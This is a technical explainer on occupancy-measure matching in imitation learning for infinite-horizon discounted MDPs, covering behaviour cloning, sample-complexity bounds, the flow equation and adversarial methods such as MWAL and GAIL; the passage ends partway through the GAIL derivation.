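# Occupancy-measure matching in imitation learning and its sample complexity in infinite-horizon Markov decision processes

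## What does it mean to imitate an expert in a Markov decision process?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from recordings of an expert, without receiving any score for its own decisions. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot arms. They use it when a behaviour is easier to show than to define. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Some methods copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Others try to match the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. To compare the two approaches and calculate how much data each needs, nearly all theorists model the decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP).

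### States, actions and values

Driving home through a grid of streets can be modeled as a Markov decision process. The state $s$ includes everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here is the crossing the car has reached. The action $a$ is the driver's choice among four directions. The transition law $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A car heading north nearly always reaches the next crossing to the north, but a closed road occasionally sends it around the block. The reward $r(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and the initial distribution $\nu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there.

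A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. To judge a policy one adds up the rewards it collects, and in the infinite-horizon version of the problem the driving never stops, so the sum needs weights to stay finite. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, supplies them: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value function is the expected discounted sum from a given state,

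$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the policy picks every action. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and the policy takes over from the second step. Two identities, the Bellman equations, tie them together:

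$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is therefore the gain or loss from deviating once from $\pi$, as when the driver takes one unusual turn and then drives as before.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a draft textbook on the theory, uses navigation on a grid as its simplest example. Moves are deterministic, and the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on arrival. The value of a state is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route.

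### Discounting and the effective horizon

The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the future matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by less than 0.00003, so a driver can practically ignore it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same reward keeps about 37% of its value. A wrong turn that leads into a traffic jam 100 crossings later is then a significant loss, so the learner has to make the right decisions even when their consequences arrive much later.

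The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the usual one-number summary of discounting. It is the total weight that discounting puts on all steps, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. It equals 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is also the largest value any policy can have. When $\gamma$ is near 1, steps beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight.

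The discount factor $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that an episode continues after each step, which makes it possible to sample from an infinite-horizon problem. Step $t$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total undiscounted reward of an episode equals the discounted value, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The episodes vary randomly in length, and their mean length is the effective horizon.

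### Stationary policies and fixed-length episodes

A policy is stationary if it chooses actions based only on the current state, not on the time or the history. In the discounted problem, a single stationary policy that never randomises can achieve the highest possible value from every starting state. This is because after one step the driver faces the same problem again from a new crossing, with all future rewards shrunk by the same factor $\gamma$, so the best action depends only on the current crossing.

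In the finite-horizon problem, by contrast, every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, rewards are usually undiscounted, and the best action can depend on how many steps remain. If home is five crossings away and a café with a small reward is two crossings away, a driver with three moves left can't reach home, so the café is the better destination. With ten moves left, home is better. A finite-horizon policy is therefore generally a list of $H$ rules, one for each step.

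Much of the theory of imitation concerns the finite-horizon problem, partly because the proofs tend to be simpler. Applied work mostly uses the infinite-horizon setting because a list of $H$ rules takes $H$ times the memory of a single rule, as Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024) note in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*. Finite-horizon results still have to be extended to that setting. For example, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) has a separate analysis to show that its algorithm can learn a stationary policy that competes with the expert in a discounted MDP.

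### The imitation problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes rewards and looks for a policy with high value. In imitation learning, the reward function exists but the learner never observes it. This is a natural assumption for a task like driving. A driver wants to arrive soon, but also slows down near a school and leaves a gap for the bus, and nobody has written down how much each of these is worth. The learner instead has a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions that an expert policy $\pi_E$ produced before learning began.

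Success still means doing well under the true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ over starting states drawn from $\nu_0$. The value gap is

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi),$$

the expert's expected discounted return minus the learner's, with rewards in $[0,1]$. The goal is to bring it below a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. This puts the learner in an odd position, because it cannot measure its own value gap. A guarantee has to hold for every reward function that the assumptions allow, since any of them might be the true one.

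The expert need not be optimal. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows an arbitrary expert policy, while the textbook draft assumes an optimal one to keep the analysis simple. If the expert is mediocre, a small value gap guarantees only that the learner is not much worse than mediocre, and the gap is negative if the learner does better than the expert.

### What the learner may use

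A learner uses three resources: expert demonstrations, its own interactions with the environment, and computation. We count them separately because using more of one can reduce the need for another. Demonstrations often take human time, while interactions take time on a robot, or on a simulator if a good one exists. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the numbers of demonstrations and interactions, and gives a lower bound that covers both.

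Many theorems ignore computation. Agarwal and colleagues analyse an imitation algorithm that uses demonstrations efficiently but is impractical to run on large problems. Even planning in a fully known MDP takes more computation as the horizon grows. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Chi, Chen and Wei, reports that the standard iterative planning method needs a number of rounds proportional to the effective horizon times a logarithm of the desired accuracy.

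How the learner may find out about the transition law matters just as much, and the literature distinguishes three access regimes:

- **Known dynamics.** The learner knows $P$ and $\nu_0$ exactly. It can work out where a candidate policy would lead and compare that with where the expert went, without moving a car.
- **Interaction with the environment.** The learner doesn't know $P$ but can run policies and watch what happens. Each run begins at a starting state and goes forward one action at a time, so the learner has to find its own way to distant states before it can learn anything about them.
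- **Recorded data only.** The learner has the demonstrations and nothing else.

Some papers assume a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. This assumption is weaker than knowing the dynamics but stronger than being able to interact with the environment, because the learner can query any state without first having to reach it.

The learner cannot ask the expert new questions in any of these regimes, but another line of work allows it to. In DAgger, as described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the learner runs its current policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. Foster and colleagues call this "online" imitation learning, but other authors use "online" for a learner that interacts with the environment and never consults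 the expert, so comparing results requires checking which meaning an author intends.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest imitation method needs only recorded data. Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the labels to predict. Given $M$ recorded pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ and a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, such as all settings of a neural network, it picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

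$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Its guarantees usually assume expert realizability, meaning that the expert's policy belongs to $\Pi$. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, doubt that this holds for human experts, who can change their behaviour over time, act irrationally or respond to things the recorded state leaves out.

A more basic difficulty would remain even if the expert did belong to $\Pi$. Behaviour cloning makes the learner accurate in the states the expert visited, but the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches. If the expert driver always took the same good route, the recordings contain nothing about the streets beside it. A learner that copies the expert almost perfectly will still miss a turn sooner or later and reach a crossing for which it has no example. Its next choice is close to a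 guess and may take it further away. The expert would have known how to get back but never had to, so no recording shows how. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) traces this observation to Pomerleau in 1989, with a closer analysis by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. The more steps remain after the first mistake, the more reward the learner can lose.

In some MDPs, a learner can easily recover from a mistake. If every side street leads back to the main road, for example, a missed turn delays the driver by only a minute. But a guarantee for all MDPs must also cover those where recovery is hard. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) construct such cases in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, where a learner that reaches a state missing from its data has no information about what the expert would do there or where any action leads.

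### How to read a sample-complexity bound

A sample-complexity statement gives an amount of data that is enough for a stated accuracy. A typical one, for behaviour cloning, comes from the textbook draft. If $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{M}}.$$

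Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $M$ turns this into a data requirement:

$$M = \frac{9\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 150 million state-action pairs. The proof shows that this many suffice even in the worst MDP the theorem covers, so the figure doesn't predict what a real task would need. An easy task or a better proof may greatly reduce it. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement scales. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the data, while squaring the number of candidate policies less than doubles it.

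Papers usually shorten such a result to $O\big(\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)\big)$. The $O$ omits a constant factor, here 9, that doesn't depend on the problem, so two algorithms with the same $O$ can differ a hundredfold in practice. The variant $\tilde O$ also omits logarithmic factors. A lower bound of $\Omega(f)$ means at least a constant times $f$. Papers tend to keep $\log|\Pi|$ even when they drop other logarithms, which is sensible because it can be large. A town with 1,000 crossings and four directions at each has $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 1,386.

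When a method uses both demonstrations and interactions, its guarantee has two parts. Viano and colleagues set one accuracy target for the demonstrations, $\varepsilon_E$, and another for the interactions, $\varepsilon$. With enough of both to meet these targets, the learned policy's total shortfall is at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_E$ on average over the algorithm's randomness, whereas the behaviour-cloning bound above holds with high probability.

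Comparing bounds across papers takes care because researchers count data in different units. Rajaraman and colleagues count whole trajectories, while Moulin and colleagues count state-action pairs. A trajectory that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ pairs on average, or 100 pairs when $\gamma = 0.99$. Multiplying by this factor isn't enough to convert between the units, because pairs from the same trajectory depend on each other, and 100 of them can carry much less information than 100 independent pairs. Keeping only the last pair of each trajectory restores independence but discards most of the data.

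Papers also scale the return differently. Moulin and colleagues define their goal using the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which always lies between 0 and 1, but their table compares algorithms by the unscaled return. When $\gamma = 0.99$, an accuracy of 0.1 on the rescaled return is a value gap of 10. Switching to the rescaled return would turn the $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the behaviour-cloning bound above into $(1-\gamma)^2$, which would look far better with the same algorithm and proof. Viano and colleagues use costs between $-1$ and $1$ instead of rewards between 0 and 1, which doubles the range, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ in their units is $\varepsilon/2$ in terms of rewards.

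In finite-horizon papers, how a bound depends on the horizon also depends on how rewards are scaled. Foster and colleagues let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and $R$. For a deterministic expert and a policy class that shares its parameters across steps, they bound the value gap after $n$ trajectories by $O(R\log|\Pi|/n)$. With $R = 1$, the horizon does not appear in the bound. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon $H$.

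## What is an occupancy measure, and why is matching it enough?

An imitation learner cannot measure its own value gap, but it can compare how often it and the expert take each action in each state. The occupancy measure expresses these frequencies as a probability distribution. If the two distributions are equal, the value gap is zero under every reward function, and if they are close, the gap is small.

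### Discounted visit frequencies

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ gives each state-action pair the weight

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a) + \gamma\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a) + \gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a) + \cdots\big],$$

where the probabilities refer to runs that start from $\nu_0$ and follow $\pi$. A visit at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$, just as a reward at that step would. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. Adding up the actions in a state gives its state occupancy, $\nu_\pi(s)=\sum_a \mu_\pi(s,a)$.

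We can read $\gamma$ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. The episode then ends at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is its last pair. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes this as averaging out time with a geometric distribution. A learner can therefore sample from its own occupancy measure by running its policy, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keeping the last pair.

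Some papers define occupancy without the factor $1-\gamma$, including *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced GAIL. Their occupancies sum to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, instead of 1, so every entry is a hundred times larger when $\gamma=0.99$. An occupancy counts decisions rather than elapsed time, so it measures how long a traveller spends somewhere only if each visit is weighted by its duration, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out.

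A two-state example is small enough to work out by hand. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and let every run start in state A. There, "stay" keeps the agent in A, and "go" moves it to B, where it remains for ever. The expert always goes. The learner goes with probability one half each time it has the choice. The expert is in A only at step 0, so its state occupancy is 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. The learner is still in A at step $t$ with probability $0.5^t$, which gives

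$$\nu_\pi(A) = 0.1\,\big(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots\big) = \frac{0.1}{0.55} \approx 0.182, \qquad \nu_\pi(B) \approx 0.818.$$

The learner divides its visits to A equally between the two actions:

| | A, stay | A, go | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Learner | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |

### The flow equation

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. No policy in the example can put all its weight on B, because every run starts in A. To find the general constraint, separate step 0 from the later steps:

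$$\nu_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s).$$

To be in $s$ at step $t \ge 1$, the agent must have been in some state $s'$ one step earlier and taken some action $a'$ that led to $s$. Hence

$$\Pr(s_t=s)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\Pr(s_{t-1}=s',a_{t-1}=a').$$

Substituting this and taking out one factor of $\gamma$ leaves the definition of $\mu_\pi$ inside the sum:

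$$\nu_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu_\pi(s',a').$$

This is the flow equation, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) reads as a conservation law for probability mass. The mass moves like traffic in a town where, at every step, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the cars leave, the same number of new cars enter at crossings chosen according to $\nu_0$, and the rest drive on. Once the traffic settles, the share of cars at each crossing is $\nu_\pi$. The learner in the example satisfies the equation at A, where $0.1 + 0.9\times0.091 = 0.182$.

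### From an occupancy back to a policy

The flow equations, one for each state, are linear in $\mu$, and adding them shows that the total mass must be one. Together with the requirement that no entry is negative, they therefore define a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. In the example, the polytope is a line segment. If $x$ is the weight on staying in A, the flow equations make the weight on going $0.1-0.1x$ and the weight on B $0.9-0.9x$. "Always go" is the endpoint $x=0$, "always stay" is the endpoint $x=1$, and the learner's occupancy measure is the point $x=1/11$.

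The derivation above shows that the occupancy measure of every policy lies in the polytope. The converse also holds: every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

$$\pi_\mu(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

For the learner in state A, this gives $0.091/0.182 = 0.5$, the example's original probability of going. The result is a theorem in Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, and Syed and colleagues give a direct proof.

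The proof comes down to uniqueness. Write $\nu$ for the state sums of $\mu$, and $P_\pi(s\mid s')$ for the probability that $\pi_\mu$ moves the agent from $s'$ to $s$. The flow equation becomes

$$\nu(s) = (1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s\mid s')\,\nu(s').$$

The state occupancy of $\pi_\mu$ solves the same equation. If $\delta$ is the difference between two solutions, the starting terms cancel and $\delta(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s\mid s')\,\delta(s')$. Applying $P_\pi$ cannot increase the sum of absolute values, so $\sum_s|\delta(s)|\le\gamma\sum_s|\delta(s)|$. Since $\gamma<1$, $\delta$ must be zero, so the two state occupancies agree, and so do the occupancy measures. Syed and colleagues instead prove uniqueness by showing that the matrix of the linear system is invertible.

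The formula for $\pi_\mu$ divides zero by zero in a state with zero occupancy. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets the policy be arbitrary there in its version of Puterman's theorem. Ho and Ermon describe the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures as one-to-one, which is true only if every state has positive occupancy. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) state precisely that policies with equal occupancy measures visit the same states and behave identically in them.

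The expert's policy doesn't have to be stationary. The derivation of the flow equation doesn't assume that the expert chooses actions from the current state alone, so a driver who remembers the whole trip also has an occupancy measure in the polytope, and some memoryless policy has the same one. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives this result for a much wider class of state spaces, including continuous ones. The driver must begin each trajectory with an empty memory, as *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) specifies.

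The same argument covers an expert who randomises between whole policies. Suppose the expert in the example flips a fair coin before each run to decide whether to always go or always stay. Its occupancy measure is the midpoint of the segment, $(0.5,\,0.05,\,0.45)$. The stationary policy with that occupancy goes with probability $0.05/0.55=1/11$ at each step in A, far from one half. Syed and colleagues use this construction to turn the mixed policies that earlier algorithms produced into stationary policies of equal value.

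### The value gap as a difference in occupancies

The discounted return adds up $\gamma^t r(s,a)$ over all steps and pairs, each weighted by the probability of that pair at that step. Summing over time first gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a) = \frac{\langle\mu_\pi,r\rangle}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\langle\mu,r\rangle$ stands for $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. With $\mu_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure, the value gap is

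$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = \frac{\langle\mu_E-\mu_\pi,\,r\rangle}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{TV}(\mu_E,\mu_\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. The inequality holds because, for rewards in $[0,1]$, the expert's advantage in expected reward is largest when the reward is 1 on every pair the expert visits more often and 0 on all the others. That advantage is then the expert's total surplus on those pairs. Both distributions sum to one, so the surplus equals the expert's deficit on the remaining pairs, and each is half the total absolute difference.

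If the reward in the example is 1 in B and 0 in A, the expert's return is 9 and the learner's is 8.18, a value gap of 0.82. The total variation distance is 0.091, so the bound is 0.91. The bound is slightly larger than the gap because it must also hold for rewards that depend on the action in A. With a reward of 1 for everything except staying in A, the returns would be 10 and 9.09, and the gap would equal the bound.

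The bound grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the behaviour-cloning bound in the textbook draft grows quadratically, because the distance between occupancies already includes every visit that follows a mistake.

Matching the occupancy measure is sufficient for a zero value gap but not necessary, since two equally good routes home can have different occupancies. Matching only the state occupancies is generally not enough. Two cars circling a block in opposite directions can visit each corner equally often, but if the streets are one-way, only one car is driving legally. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game with shared rewards in which the learned and expert policies have identical state occupancies. With rewards rescaled to $[0,1]$, the expert's return is $5/6$ of the effective horizon and the learner's is zero.

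The return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. In the example, a policy that goes with probability $p$ has value $9p/(0.1+0.9p)$, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Finding the best policy for a known reward is therefore a linear program over the polytope, and finding the policy whose occupancy is nearest the expert's is a convex problem over the same set. Both problems are much harder for a parameterized policy, such as a neural network, because the map from parameters to occupancies is highly non-convex, as Milosevic and Scherf stress.

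### How the possible rewards determine the distance

Total variation protects the learner against every reward function with values in $[0,1]$, including absurd ones that pay only for turning left at one particular crossing. If the learner can rule some rewards out, a weaker form of matching is enough. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of rewards it considers possible, and define

$$d_{\mathcal R}(\mu_E,\mu_\pi) = \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\langle\mu_E-\mu_\pi,\,r\rangle.$$

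The distance $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the learner's largest shortfall over all rewards in $\mathcal{R}$, per unit of effective horizon. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, the value gap is at most $d_{\mathcal R}/(1-\gamma)$. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction with costs and lists the distances that result from different classes. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains all rewards in $[0,1]$, $d_{\mathcal R}$ is exactly the total variation distance. The paper's class allows costs from $-1$ to $1$, so its distance is twice as large.

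Suppose the learner drives along a street parallel to the expert's. They share no states, so the total variation distance between their occupancy measures is 1, just as it would be if the learner had driven out of town. If similar places have similar rewards, this greatly overstates how much their expected rewards can differ. A reward is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two state-action pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs. For this class, $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the learner's probability mass must move to match the expert's. By this measure, the learner on the parallel street is only one block from the expert. Zhu and colleagues favour such distances early in training, when learner and expert often have few states in common, but warn that the result depends heavily on how distance is measured. For instance, straight-line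 distance would put opposite banks of a river close together even if there were no bridge.

A third class assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w$ whose Euclidean length is at most 1. For driving, the features might record speed, collisions and time on the grass. The reward then depends on the occupancy measure only through the feature expectations $\bar\phi_\pi=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

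$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\frac{w\cdot(\bar\phi_{\pi_E}-\bar\phi_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{\|\bar\phi_{\pi_E}-\bar\phi_\pi\|_2}{1-\gamma}.$$

This idea goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which defines feature expectations without the factor $1-\gamma$. One of its tests used a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, so a full occupancy measure has 65,536 entries. The reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in, so the learner had to match only 64 numbers. It could move differently from the expert within a region without losing any reward.

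The saving depends on choosing the right features. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by at most $\varepsilon_R$ everywhere, the error can widen the value gap by as much as $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) includes this term explicitly. With $\gamma=0.99$, a misfit of 0.01 could therefore widen the gap by 2 units of return. Ho and Ermon object that linear classes are often too narrow for the learned policy to resemble the expert's.

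With finite data from a large environment, most entries of the recorded occupancy are zero. Ho and Ermon note that a learner matching it exactly could never visit a state-action pair missing from the recordings. GAIL therefore uses a smoother comparison, related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Language models are an extreme case, because the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token, so few states recur. The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead matches the distribution of features of whole responses.

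### What matching does not guarantee

Even a perfect match leaves the learner's behaviour undetermined in states the expert never visits. This does no harm as long as runs begin from the same $\nu_0$ and the transition law stays the same, because the learner never visits those states either. If roadworks later force the car onto a side street the expert never took, the guarantee no longer applies.

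With several agents, such gaps can matter even when the environment stays the same. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a routing app that learns to give directions by imitating an earlier version, and whose drivers may ignore its advice if another route suits them better. In one game they construct, the learned and expert recommendations have identical occupancy measures as long as every agent follows them. If one agent deviates, the game reaches a state that the expert's recommendations never lead to. The expert's recommendations in that state would have made the deviation unprofitable, but even unlimited demonstrations would not include them. The learner's own recommendations there may let the agent gain an amount proportional to the horizon by deviating.

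Bergerault and colleagues extend the example to discounted games, where a player's gain from deviating can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the order of the largest possible return. If the expert visits every state, exact matching recovers its whole policy, so the learned policy is a Nash equilibrium whenever the expert's is, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. Tang and colleagues prove that with a single agent, the extra incentive to deviate equals the ordinary value gap, so the difficulty disappears.

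Matching also guarantees only that the average returns are equal. The coin-flipping expert in the two-state example earns 9 on half its runs and nothing on the others. The stationary policy with the same occupancy leaves A with probability $1/11$ at each step, so it eventually reaches B on practically every run. Both average 4.5, but the standard deviation is 4.5 for the expert and about 2.8 for the stationary policy, a difference that would matter to most people if the returns were from investments.

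Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, show that letting the policy depend on the time step doesn't solve the problem in general. They construct a three-step task with returns between 0 and 3, and an expert with memory whose return distribution is at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance from that of every memoryless policy. A policy that also tracks the reward collected so far can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly, but this requires knowing the reward function.

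Matching also does not improve on a poor expert. If a learner beats the expert by some amount under a reward $r$ with values in $[0,1]$, it falls short by the same amount under $1-r$, which is also a reward in $[0,1]$. A learner that must be protected against every such reward can therefore do no better than copy the expert, including the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire make the same criticism of matching feature expectations, noting that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

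They address this by using prior knowledge about which features are good. If all the weights are nonnegative, $1-r$ is no longer guaranteed to be a possible reward, and the learner can look for a policy that beats the expert on every feature at once. Syed and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with $\gamma=0.9$, using an expert that drove slowly and never hit another car. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings of speed, collisions and staying on the road, the return was 6.32 for the expert, 8.76 for the game-based algorithm, and 7.26 for a linear program with the same theoretical guarantee. In separate grid tests, however, the linear program was up to a hundred times faster than the game-based algorithm.

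## How do adversarial methods match occupancies?

The distance $d_{\mathcal R}$ between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures is itself a maximum over rewards. A learner that tries to make it as small as possible therefore has to solve

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\langle\mu_E-\mu_\pi,\,r\rangle,$$

which is a game between two players. The reward player looks for a reward under which the expert beats the learner by a wide margin, and the policy player looks for a policy that narrows the margin. Adversarial imitation methods have the players move in turn, many times over. The methods differ mainly in which rewards they allow and in how much computation each move takes.

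### Apprenticeship learning

The earliest adversarial methods match feature expectations. Suppose every trip home follows either the river road or the hill road, and two features record the discounted share of time on each. The expert takes each road on half its trips, so its feature expectations are $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

The projection method of Abbeel and Ng starts from an arbitrary policy, for example one that always takes the river road and has feature expectations $m=(1,0)$. Each iteration has three steps:

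1. Subtract $m$ from the expert's point and use the difference as reward weights. In the example the weights are $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, which pay for the hill road and charge for the river road.
2. Find the best policy for that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Here it always takes the hill road, and its point is $(0,1)$.
3. Draw the line through $m$ and the new policy's point, and move $m$ to the place on it nearest the expert's point.

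The line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ passes through $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so one iteration is enough. The learner attains this point by tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose between its two policies. With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the method comes close enough for a value gap of $\varepsilon$ after

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

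iterations. Their guarantee concerns the return of the learned policy, and the rewards computed along the way can be wrong. The expert in the example has no preference between the roads, yet the only reward the method computed favours the hill road.

Syed and Schapire made the game explicit. They wrote it as a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy. The number of columns grows exponentially with the number of states, so even a small town's matrix is too large to store. Their algorithm, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), needs only one column at a time. In each of $T$ rounds the policy player finds the best policy for the current weights, and the reward player then multiplies the weight on feature $i$ by

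$$\beta^{(\bar\phi_{\pi,i}-\bar\phi_{E,i}+2)/4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

Since $\beta<1$, features on which the learner outperforms the expert lose weight relative to those on which it does worse. The final policy is a mixture that selects each round's policy with probability $1/T$.

With $k$ features, MWAL needs a number of rounds proportional to $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for the projection method. Going from 64 features to 4,096 therefore doubles the number of rounds for MWAL and multiplies it by 128 for the projection method. Both methods solve an entire reinforcement-learning problem in every round, which is feasible for a small grid with known transitions but generally not for a simulated robot with a neural-network policy.

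### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

GAIL replaces that inner problem with a single policy step. Ho and Ermon derived it by asking which policy results from inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, and then training on that reward.

Their version of the two stages uses two extra terms. The causal entropy

$$H(\mu)=-\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\ln\pi_\mu(a\mid s)$$

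measures how random the actions are, on average over the states the policy visits. The regulariser $\psi(r)$ is a convex penalty that discourages some rewards, so that the first stage doesn't overfit a small dataset. Written for rewards instead of Ho and Ermon's costs, the stages are

$$\tilde r=\arg\max_r\Big[\langle\mu_E,r\rangle-\max_\mu\big(\langle\mu,r\rangle+H(\mu)\big)-\psi(r)\Big],\qquad \tilde\mu=\arg\max_\mu\big[\langle\mu,\tilde r\rangle+H(\mu)\big],$$

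where $\mu$ ranges over the polytope of occupancy measures. The first stage finds a reward that makes the expert look good compared with every other policy, and the second finds the best policy for that reward.

Both stages involve the same function,

$$L(\mu,r)=\langle\mu_E-\mu,\,r\rangle-H(\mu)-\psi(r).$$

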